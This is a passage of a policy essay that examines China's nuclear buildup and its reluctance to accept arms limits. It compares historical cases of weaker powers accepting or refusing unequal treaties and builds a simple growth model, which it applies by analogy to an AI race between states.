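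The design of the silo fields fits a fear of being disarmed. They are farther inland than nearly all of China's other intercontinental missile bases, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to aim at each one separately. China is also building the radars and satellites it would need to launch its missiles before an incoming strike landed. The Pentagon believes that China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three or four minutes.

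The number of silos that hold missiles is uncertain. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100. Korda and his colleagues, who study the fields in commercial satellite images, have not seen enough to confirm this, though the Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted communications. American intelligence also found that corruption in the missile force had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. In spring 2024, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably put there to hide repairs.

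Others see a more ambitious purpose. Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general testifying to Congress, said that the expanding force would give Chinese leaders new options for nuclear coercion. A Carnegie Endowment study (2024) questioned whether China still held to its traditionally limited goal, since its leaders now speak of a "powerful strategic deterrent" system. Goldstein (2022), however, did not think that China was trying to overtake the United States. In *Raising the Minimum*, he attributed the buildup at least partly to worsening relations and to American missile defence and nuclear doctrine. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that there was a single cause. The likely motives they list include surviving a first strike, penetrating missile defences, gaining national prestige and becoming a world-class military power.

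### Will China have 1,000 warheads by 2030?

The Pentagon first projected in 2021 that China could have 1,000 warheads by 2030, and it has kept that forecast. China had 620 in January 2026, so it would need to add 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the beginning of 2030, or 76 a year to reach it by the end. China added warheads at that pace in the early 2020s, but SIPRI estimates that it added about 20 in 2025.

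The United States has a poor record of forecasting the size of China's nuclear arsenal. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the Pentagon's figure for 2020. The Pentagon's 2022 projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 seems to have simply assumed that the growth rate of 2019 to 2021 would continue, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and Johns, 2024). The Pentagon has since stopped publishing that projection. Korda nevertheless finds 1,000 warheads by 2030 increasingly plausible.

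China probably has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads. It would need to make more to go much beyond that number. Two new reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast, could produce the plutonium, although China says they are for civilian use. Zhang thinks the supply of material is a weaker constraint than many assume, and that China's readiness and its submarine force are more serious limits.

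In the autumn of 2025, Trump told American generals that China would be "equal" in five years. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026), a hawkish critique, quotes the remark. None of the published estimates supports his prediction. Even 1,500 warheads would be well under half the present American stockpile.

### One meeting, then refusals

Biden's extension of New START did not lead China to negotiate. In January 2022 China joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. But Chinese and American officials did not meet to discuss nuclear arms control until November 2023, nearly three years after the extension. China then declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

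China treated the talks as something the United States wanted and would get only by behaving better elsewhere. Its complaint had nothing to do with warheads, inspections or missile defence. This is hard to reconcile with the view that China judges arms control only by its effect on the nuclear balance. It fits better with general distrust, though a government that already didn't want to negotiate might have welcomed the excuse.

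Trump proposed three-way talks again in his second term, and China refused again in August 2025. OODA Loop's *What to know about China's newly modernized nuclear arsenal*, a short news digest, says China called the proposal "unreasonable". By then China had about 600 warheads, twice as many as when it first refused, but its language was much the same.

In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China repeated its demand that the largest nuclear powers cut first and said that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". That claim is difficult to test because, as Kristensen and colleagues observe, China has never said what it would count as an arms race. A month later, the Pentagon complained that Beijing had "no appetite" for broader arms control, or even for an arrangement for the two countries to warn each other of missile launches. Such an arrangement would not limit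 any weapons and would reveal little about the size of China's stockpile.

### New START ends and the contacts resume

New START expired in February 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries negotiated a successor, but Trump rejected the offer. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China. In the Arms Control Association editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, blames Trump for letting the treaty lapse without trying to replace it. The expiry also ended the exchange of official data that public estimates of American and Russian deployments had relied on.

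That same month an American under-secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, the day the Vienna talks opened without it. China called the accusation "completely groundless". The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty had recorded two small seismic events near China's test site that day but could not tell what caused them. A Norwegian monitoring group said one might have been a natural earthquake.

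In May, before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that China had already ruled out discussing the size of its stockpile. It also described Chinese concern about Golden Dome, the missile defence system Trump announced in 2025. That concern is understandable, because the head of US Strategic Command has said his staff are choosing places to protect from "attacks by nuclear-armed adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

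Trump called again for three-way talks in September. That month American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the two governments had been meeting quietly about China's growing arsenal and the alleged test. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) covers what followed. CNN reported on 6 October that Washington had discussed exchanging visits to test sites and that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories. An American official then repeated the test accusation at a public United Nations event, in a presentation that several diplomats found "confrontational". On 9 October senior Chinese officials denied having proposed the laboratory visits.

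It is unclear how much China has discussed in private. American officials say China's arsenal came up, but the Association's later account mentions only the test allegations, and no Chinese official has confirmed talking about numbers.

### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The leaders of the three countries had never met together before. After about 80 minutes they issued a short declaration repeating the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence and promising to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

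The three leaders did not agree to any numerical limit or set out steps towards one, the latter noted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They announced no arms control talks and gave no timetable even for the dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

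China had now agreed to meet the United States and Russia as a group of three, which it had refused to do since 2019. But it had discussed nuclear risks before. Fu had offered in 2020 to discuss them among the five recognised nuclear powers, and those five have held such discussions on and off since 2010. Kimball found the declaration weaker than the five powers' 2022 statement, which had at least expressed a wish to make progress on disarmament.

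Xi said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). China has long held this position, but it usually adds that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The published remarks attracted attention because they left out that condition. The omission may be a signal, or it may be politeness from the host of a summit about peace. China had put the demand in writing only a year earlier, so it would be premature to conclude that China had dropped it unless a formal policy document also left it out.

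In an interview with Fox News that morning, before the meeting, Trump said that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said that China answered "okay" and then asked, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" He called deep cuts "a hard thing to do".

If this is accurate, China is asking for a much smaller American cut than before. Taking 2,000 warheads from today's American stockpile would leave 1,700. That is a cut of 54 percent, while matching China in 2020 would have required a cut of 91 percent. If China stopped at 620, the United States would still have almost three times as many. The cut to the stockpile would be smaller still if retired warheads counted toward the 2,000. The United States has 1,342 of them. Dismantling them all would cover two-thirds of the total, and taking the rest from the stockpile would leave about 3,040 usable warheads, nearly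 five times China's.

Trump's claim warrants caution because he was paraphrasing and did not say who had made the offer or when. Neither the declaration nor Xinhua's account mentions the offer. Trump had also said in May 2019 that China wanted a deal, days before it refused.

### Which explanations fit

The narrow form of distrust explains China's later conduct poorly. If China stayed away because it suspected a plot to end New START, the treaty's extension in 2021 should have made a difference, and there is no sign that it did. When the treaty did expire, China had no part in its expiry. Chinese officials may well have believed in the plot in 2020, but that belief can't have been what kept China out afterwards.

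Broader distrust of the United States fits the timing well. Between the refusal of August 2025 and the Shenzhen declaration, China's arsenal grew by perhaps 20 warheads, so a narrowing gap cannot explain why it became more accommodating. Its relations with Washington had changed much more. By November 2026 Xi was speaking of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" with the United States, and he had received Trump in Beijing earlier that year. The break over Taiwan fits the same pattern. This evidence is limited, because China refused arms control in 2025 and accepted only a conversation about risk in 2026. Relations with Washington seem to affect whether China will talk, but there is no evidence yet that they affect whether it will accept a limit.

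China still refuses to discuss its stockpile, and since 2017 it has not reported its separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This secrecy has not eased as the force has grown, even though anyone with access to commercial satellite pictures can now count the silos. That lends some support to Wu Riqiang's view that the secrecy is a political and cultural habit rather than only a way to protect a small force. But it might also persist for a military reason. An attacker who doesn't know which of 320 silos hold missiles has to aim at all of them, and declarations like those under New START would reveal which ones do. The record doesn't show whether habit or calculation explains the secrecy, but either would make China resist inspection for a long time.

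The two motives that are hardest to separate are catching up with the United States and countering its missile defences. The pursuit of parity looks doubtful, because warhead production slowed while the United States still had six times as many warheads, and no official projection has China drawing level. Zhang points out that in the 1980s China judged its force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped building although both superpowers were far ahead. If China really did offer to halt its buildup in return for the United States cutting 2,000 warheads, and meant it, that would be further evidence against parity. But China may have chosen a condition it expected Washington to refuse, as Fu admitted doing in 2020.

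But if China wanted to catch up only until it had enough warheads, it would behave nearly the same as if it feared missile defence, because how many is enough depends on American defences and first-strike weapons. With either motive, we would expect China to build silos far inland, launch early-warning satellites, refuse a freeze at 320 warheads and keep building at 620. The slowdown doesn't show which motive is more likely, because corruption or production problems could have caused it, and it began before Golden Dome existed.

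For the AI comparison, this only partly supports the first step of the inference. China's conduct is consistent with refusing a freeze because it was behind, but it may have been behind the arsenal it thought it needed to be safe rather than the American total. A government seeking that kind of safety could accept permanent second place once it felt secure, while a government set on parity would not.

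The best test of which kind of government this is would be an American offer to limit missile defences in exchange for a cap on Chinese warheads. Zhang expects the extent of China's buildup to depend heavily on which defences and first-strike weapons Washington builds. If that is right, China should be interested in such an offer. But Washington ruled out limits on missile defences in 2020 and is now building Golden Dome.

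## Other weaker powers offered unequal limits

China's refusal of one vague proposal is little evidence of how weaker powers behave. Other governments that were behind have been offered unequal limits, and several accepted. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the American one in 1922. The Soviet Union turned down international control of atomic energy in 1946 but agreed to limits on missiles in 1972. China signed a ban on nuclear tests in 1996, when the United States had conducted more than twenty times as many tests as China. That signature is the strongest evidence here against the view that China always refuses limits that lock in its disadvantage.

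### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages as international control took hold, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch also wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

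Goldschmidt, a former director of the French Atomic Energy Commission, estimates that the United States then had about half a dozen bombs, and about two dozen by mid-1948. Figures the US government later declassified are higher, at nine and 50. The Soviet Union had no bombs, so for it the plan amounted to a freeze at zero, with a promise that the United States would give up its own later.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then set up the international authority. The Soviet Union argued that it could not negotiate fairly while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. China's demand that the largest nuclear powers cut first rests on a similar complaint.

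Stalin's papers suggest that better terms would not have changed the outcome. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that he launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative could help do that even if no one accepted it. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

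The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. This is the clearest refusal of the four, but it is weak evidence of how weaker powers respond to unequal terms, because Stalin would apparently have refused equal ones too.

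### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building for ten years, scrap the ships under construction and fix their total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3. The resulting limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

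Japan's allowance was thus 60 percent of the American one. The Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70 percent to win a war in the western Pacific, where it would be fighting close to home. The US Navy's calculations were similar, which is why the Americans insisted on 60, as Tadashi Nakatani explains in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The disputed ten percentage points came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. By Japan's own count, its fleet was already 70.5 percent as strong as the American one, so it was being asked to accept a lower ratio than it had.

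Japan accepted the unequal limit largely because of Kato Tomosaburo, its chief delegate, who was also an admiral and the navy minister. Kato overrode the naval officers in his delegation, arguing that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford the race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw a military benefit, since the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. Hughes had offered to scrap about 845,000 tons of American ships, built or unfinished, against about 449,000 of Japan's. If the race had continued, Japan would probably have ended up well below 60 percent of American tonnage.

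In return for the lower ratio, Kato also got Article XIX of the treaty, which barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would therefore have no strongly defended base nearby. Some American naval officers disliked this clause as much as their Japanese counterparts disliked the ratio, because the clause left the Philippines and Guam exposed.

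The bargain held for more than a decade, but it did not cap the total tonnage of cruisers, so the navies began competing to build them. When a conference in London took up the smaller ships in 1930, Japanese officers who had never accepted the ratio began to challenge it openly. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Japan's consent had depended on Kato's ability, as navy minister, to silence objections within his own service, and he had died in 1923.

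### SALT I, 1972

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson offered the Soviet Union a freeze much like the one Washington seemed to have in mind for China. It would have been verified and would have covered the number and characteristics of both countries' long-range missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, which declined the offer.

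Over the next eight years the United States stopped at 1,054 of these missiles while the Soviet Union kept building. In May 1972 they signed the SALT I interim agreement, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze land-based launchers for five years at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, counting those under construction. It also let the Soviet Union have up to 950 missiles on submarines, against 710 for the United States, if it retired older ones.

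The Soviet Union had gone from far behind to well ahead in launchers, but it still had only about 2,500 warheads to the United States' 5,700. The United States also had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and had begun fitting several warheads to each missile. Each country trailed by one measure and led by another, so each could tell its generals that it had come out ahead. American senators were harder to persuade. Congress approved the agreement but asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

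The agreement gave the Soviet Union recognition as an equal, which the United States had not granted before. The Soviet Union could still put more warheads on its missiles, and it had about 5,000 by 1979. It also gained from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, which limited each country to two small missile-defence sites. SALT I expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep observing it, and they broadly did so until the Reagan administration abandoned the limits in 1986.

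This case fits the inference about AI better than the others do. A government that was behind refused a freeze, built until it had caught up in what the agreement counted, and then signed. But it had fewer than half as many warheads as its rival when it signed, so it had not waited for parity in everything.

### China and the test ban, 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size. When it opened for signature in September 1996, the United States had conducted 1,050 tests and China 45, according to *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025). This ratio of 23 to one is slightly wider than the gap in warheads that Fu Cong called "huge" in 2019. The treaty would also make the gap permanent, because no country could learn from further explosions. Wu argues that it locked China's programme "at a low technical level", especially in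 the reliability of its warheads and the design of new ones. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that China nevertheless signed second, after the United States.

Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call this the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verification. In an earlier treaty, in 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and tried to bring China in. China, which had not yet exploded a bomb, denounced that treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (quoted in Lewis 2004, *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*).

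The main change in between was that China had finished the tests it needed. Lewis traces the preparations to 1986, when two leading weapons scientists, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, feared that Washington would soon accept a ban. They reasoned that the Americans were learning less from each new test and could stop with little loss whenever politics favoured it. Deng was dying, but he and Yu had a colleague draft a report asking the Communist Party's Central Committee for faster testing, so that China could complete a smaller warhead before a ban, and the committee approved.

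In October 1993 China carried out the first full-scale test of a warhead for the DF-31, a mobile intercontinental missile. That same month it promised to help conclude a test ban by 1996. Early in 1994 Chinese officials indicated that "five or six" tests remained, and China then conducted six. Gill and Medeiros calculate that these took 25 months, a rate more than twice China's average. Some of the tests took place in July and August, outside China's usual testing season, which also suggests that it was hurrying.

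China's diplomats meanwhile made sure the talks did not finish first. Chinese participants told Lewis they had instructions not to agree before 1996. They asked for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, an American promise of no first use, and a satellite monitoring system that most delegations thought too expensive. They dropped all three demands in 1996. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), written before the talks ended, blamed China and France in particular for preventing an early finish. Lewis doubts that China's tactics caused any delay in the end, because the United States did not accept a ban that covered even the smallest explosions until August 1995.

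China was more willing to stop testing than to let foreign inspectors check that it had stopped. Inspection was the one issue on which it seemed ready to walk away, and its ambassador, Sha Zukang, said publicly that the negotiations would succeed or fail on it. The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless a majority of the treaty's 51-member executive council voted against it. China feared that inspectors would spy and wanted two-thirds to vote in favour. The chairman's draft required a simple majority of 26 in favour. After private talks with the Americans in August 1996, China got the number raised to 30 and accepted that governments could base requests on evidence from their own satellites and other monitoring equipment.

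### Why China signed

Not everyone in Beijing liked the decision. According to Gill and Medeiros, the armed forces and the weapons laboratories did not oppose a treaty in principle but said China was "not technically ready". They worried that the United States had the money and computers to maintain its warheads without testing, and that American missile defences might one day make China's simpler weapons useless. The foreign ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that a ban would discourage other countries from acquiring the bomb and help keep the peace that China's economy needed. The leadership sided with the diplomats. When it announced the end of testing in July 1996, it took care to praise the scientists and soldiers who had built the bomb.

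China was also under pressure from abroad. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had complained about fallout from its test site, and Japan had suspended its grants to China in 1995, though these were only a small part of Japanese aid. In its announcement, China described its halt to testing as partly "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states".

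Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, bases the best-known explanation on this pressure. In *Social States*, he asks why governments sometimes cooperate when it does nothing for their material power. One of his answers is social influence, in which diplomats who spend years among their peers come to care about praise and condemnation for their own sake. On this view, China gave up something of military value because it did not want to be the country that wrecked a treaty nearly everyone supported.

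Lewis disagrees, because he thinks China had planned all along to stop testing in 1996. He quotes a State Department memorandum from early 1994 that mentions evidence of the plan and notes that earlier American protests had met with "a stock reply". He also tests Johnston's theory on the next treaty, a proposed ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The ban had similar backing and would have required little change from China, which had stopped making plutonium for weapons around 1990. If China feared isolation, it should have supported the ban. Instead, after Washington announced new spending on missile defence in January 1999, China refused to negotiate unless the conference also took up weapons in space, and the resulting deadlock lasted for years.

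Johnston and Lewis interpret similar interviews differently. Chinese officials often told both of them that China's image would have suffered if it had stayed out, but played this down when asked directly. Johnston thinks the officials did not like to admit that pressure works on China, while Lewis thinks their direct answers were truthful. Ambrosetti (2010), reviewing Johnston's book, objects to separating reputation from material power, because a good reputation can bring a government resources and a powerful state can organise condemnation.

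Lewis has the better evidence on timing. A government that plans its last test series ten years ahead has not suddenly given in to criticism. But his account is less convincing about why China stopped testing than about when it was able to. Deng and Yu asked for a faster programme because the Americans might stop testing and because they expected a ban to limit China too, although China could have ignored it, as it had ignored the 1963 treaty. They must have assumed that by then staying outside a ban would do China too much harm. Reputation was probably one reason to expect that China would have to join, and the test programme was arranged so that China would give up little by joining.

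China also gained from binding others. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which summarises a study by the Chinese delegate Zou Yunhua, says that China insisted on one condition besides its demands on inspection: the treaty could not take effect until every state capable of testing had joined. That meant the five recognised nuclear powers, Israel, Pakistan and, most importantly for China, India. An unequal limit is easier to accept if it also holds back a rival that is further behind. India saw that the treaty would hold it back in this way and refused to sign.

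### An unratified promise and a disputed test

The treaty has never entered into force. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. China's legislature normally approves whatever security measures the government sends it, so the delay must be deliberate. SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts* suggests that China may be waiting for the Americans before it formally gives up the option of testing. Meanwhile, China has helped build monitoring stations on its territory, and its 2025 white paper still called for upholding the treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*.

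This weakens the test ban as a counterexample. China bargained hard over the inspection procedures, but no inspector can use them until the treaty takes effect. For 30 years China has instead lived with a voluntary halt to testing, which is monitored from a distance and which it could end more easily than it could leave a treaty in force.

The United States now says that China did not keep even to that, alleging a secret test on 22 June 2020. On 17 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, but that independent experts did not immediately agree.

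The treaty's monitoring organisation has not confirmed the claim. CTBTO (2026) said the same day that its network can identify only nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, far above the small events it had recorded. American officials put the alleged test at about 10 tons. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test on that date and concluded that, if there was one, China must have muffled it, which engineers can do by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, also calls the seismic evidence inconclusive.

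Wu's point about China's low technical level suggests a motive for cheating but is not evidence that China cheated. Even if the accusation is true, China may have gained little. Lewis cites a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that tests of up to 10 tons would probably escape detection but would be useful mainly for safety checks and for proving very weak bombs. But if the explosion was muffled, it could have been larger than its tremor suggests, and more useful. China has conducted no acknowledged test since July 1996, and the United States disputes whether it has conducted any.

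### What separated acceptance from refusal

| | Gap at the time | What the weaker side received | What it could still build | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | About 6 American bombs, no Soviet ones | A promise of later American disarmament | No atomic weapons | Refused |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan's fleet about 70% of America's | A smaller American fleet and no new Pacific fortifications | Cruisers and other smaller ships | Until the end of 1936 |
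| SALT I, 1972 | 5,700 American warheads, 2,500 Soviet | Recognition as an equal and limits on missile defence | More warheads on each missile | Five years formally, about 14 in practice |
| Test ban, 1996 | 1,050 American tests, 45 Chinese | Stricter voting on inspections and a ban on rivals' tests | Any number of missiles and of warheads already tested | Signed but never in force |

The size of the gap does not predict whether the weaker power will accept limits. China signed the nuclear test ban when the United States had conducted 23 tests for each Chinese one, yet in 2020 it refused to discuss a limit when the US lead in stockpiled warheads was 12 to one. The weaker side also did not have to catch up before agreeing to limits, except in SALT I, and then only in launchers. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) likewise says that, across China's whole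 record, its cooperation has not come from finally matching the United States in some military capability.

What the weaker side could still build is a better guide to whether it would accept a limit. Under the limits they accepted, Japan could build cruisers, the Soviet Union could multiply its warheads, and China could produce as many copies of its new warhead as it liked. China has since produced them on a large scale, and no one has proved that it broke the test ban. The proposals they rejected were stricter. The Baruch Plan would have barred the Soviet Union from having atomic weapons, and a freeze at 320 warheads would have stopped the buildup that China had already begun.

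Each government that signed also got some relief from what it feared most. Japan feared an American fleet based close to its shores, the Soviet Union feared American missile defences, and China feared inspectors who could roam freely. In 2020 Washington offered China nothing comparable and ruled out limits on missile defence, the subject China most wanted to raise.

The test ban does not show that China would accept a cap on numbers, though. Gill and Medeiros report that in the early 1980s China said it would consider joining talks once the superpowers had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead. The American stockpile fell from about 23,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 3,750 in 2020, a cut of 84 percent, and China still called the gap too large. Because China's demand changed as the other side came closer to meeting it, it may have been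 more a polite refusal than a real condition for joining.

Four cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered. All three signed agreements left governments free to build something and came with compensation, so they don't show whether either would have been enough alone. Historians also remember treaties better than failed offers, which makes acceptance look more common than it was. The weaker side accepted in three of the four cases above, but counting the test ban that China rejected in 1963 and the freeze that the Soviet Union declined in 1964 as separate cases would make it three of six.

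## What theory predicts for a party that is behind

The agreements of 1922, 1972 and 1996 all allowed the weaker signatories to keep building something. Simple arithmetic shows why that matters so much to a party that is behind, and when even a strict freeze would be in its interest.

### A small model

Suppose the leading party has L units of whatever an agreement would limit, such as warheads or AI chips, and the lagging party has F. The leader's total grows by a fraction g each year and the lagging party's by a fraction h. With no agreement, the ratio between them after t years is:

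(L / F) × ((1 + g) / (1 + h))^t

If h is larger than g, the ratio shrinks, and the lagging party catches up after ln(L / F) ÷ ln((1 + h) / (1 + g)) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If g is larger, it never catches up.

Suppose the leader has 100 units and the lagging party has 20. If the leader grows 10 percent a year and the lagging party 40 percent, they are equal after about 6.7 years, with roughly 189 units each. If the leader instead grows 40 percent a year and the lagging party 10 percent, after five years the leader has 538 units and the lagging party 32, and the ratio between them has risen from five to one to about 17 to one.

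The table compares this with four kinds of limit. The ratio limit allows the leader 150 units and the lagging party 90, the same proportion Japan accepted in 1922. The growth cap holds each party to 10 percent a year.

| | Lagging party grows faster: its share of the leader's total after five years | Years to parity | Lagging party grows slower: its share after five years | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
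| No agreement | 67% | 6.7 | 6% | Never |
| Freeze | 20% | Never | 20% | Never |
| Equal ceiling of 150 | 72% | 6.0 | 21% | 21 |
| Ratio limit of 150 and 90 | 60% | Never | 21% | Never |
| Growth cap of 10% | 20% | Never | 20% | Never |

A lagging party that cares about its standing relative to the leader should therefore refuse a freeze if it is growing faster than the leader and sign one if it is growing more slowly, regardless of the present gap. That may be why the size of the gap predicted so poorly who signed in the historical cases.

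In both situations, an equal ceiling is better for the lagging party than no agreement. If the lagging party is the faster one, any ceiling between 100 and 189 brings parity forward, and a ceiling of 100 would bring it in 4.8 years. A ceiling above 189 would have no effect until after the two parties had reached parity. If the lagging party is the slower one, an equal ceiling lets it reach parity in 21 years instead of never.

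The growth cap applies the same rule to both parties, but in practice it restrains only the one growing faster. When that is the party that is behind, the cap fixes the ratio at five to one, as a freeze would, while the absolute gap widens from 80 units to 129 in five years.

A government that watches only the absolute gap can also misjudge its prospects. If the lagging party grows at 40 percent, it adds 8 units in the first year while the leader adds 10. The gap widens from 80 to 82 before it begins to close, so the lagging party might think it is losing when it is on course to catch up.

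No government knows these growth rates in advance. Suppose the lagging party thinks either situation is possible and judges a freeze by the share of the leader's total it can expect after five years. The freeze guarantees it 20 percent. Without the freeze it will have either 67 percent or 6 percent, so refusing gives it a higher expected share if it thinks it has more than a 23 percent chance of growing faster. It has much more to gain than to lose because its share is already low. A government that dreaded falling to 6 percent would refuse only if it thought its chance of growing faster was higher than that.

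The leader has the opposite preferences. It wants a freeze when its rival is catching up and no agreement when its own lead is growing. If both parties care only about their relative standing and agree about who is growing faster, no limit will be acceptable to both. For an agreement to be possible, it must offer something besides standing, such as lower costs, less danger or a concession on another subject, or the parties must disagree about which of them will gain ground.

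Two of the historical cases fit this pattern. Japan was losing the naval race when it accepted a lower ratio in 1922, and the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly when it declined a freeze in 1964. This is only mild support, since historians who already know what a country decided can nearly always find growth rates to explain it.

### Relative gains and promises that expire

International relations scholars debated in the late 1980s and early 1990s how much governments care about relative standing. Joseph Grieco proposed that a state values an outcome at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is the other state's gain, and k measures how much the first state minds the other gaining more.

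In the example, if there is no agreement and the lagging party grows more slowly than the leader, it gains 12 units in five years while the leader gains 438. Under a freeze, neither gains anything. By Grieco's formula, the lagging party prefers the freeze if k is above about 0.03, so even a slight concern for relative gains is enough for it to give up its own growth. If the lagging party grows faster than the leader, it gains 88 units to the leader's 61 and refuses the freeze whatever the value of k.

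Duncan Snidal replied that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises, because a state that loses ground to one partner may gain on several others. His argument applies much less when two countries are far ahead of everyone else. Robert Powell argued that a rival's larger gain matters if the rival could later use it in a war, and matters much less if war would be too destructive to consider. By that reasoning, a Chinese government that was sure of its nuclear deterrent could tolerate a bigger American lead in AI than one that feared AI might help the United States defeat the deterrent.

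A promise may also not survive a change in power. James Fearon pointed out in the 1990s that two governments may fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both, because one of them will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Powell developed the same idea. A lagging party asked to accept a freeze in return for money or trade has good reason to wonder how long the payments would last.

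Stafford and Trager (2022) work through this problem for AI in a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*. Suppose the leader pays the lagging party every year to stay out of the race. As the leader pulls ahead, the lagging party loses the ability to race effectively, so the leader no longer has a reason to pay. The lagging party expects this and rejects the deal at the start. A single large payment also fails, because the lagging party could take the money and go on racing.

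Their alternative resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. The leader would keep sharing some of its older discoveries, and the lagging party would stop pursuing the most powerful systems. The lagging party's knowledge would keep growing, so it could always threaten to re-enter the race if the leader stopped sharing.

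When the rewards of both ordinary advances and final victory are high, the sharing deal works only if the gap is moderate. In one numerical example, it holds when the lagging party is two discoveries behind. If that party is only one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. A leader that waits until its lead is overwhelming may therefore no longer be able to make a credible promise.

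### What inspections can give away

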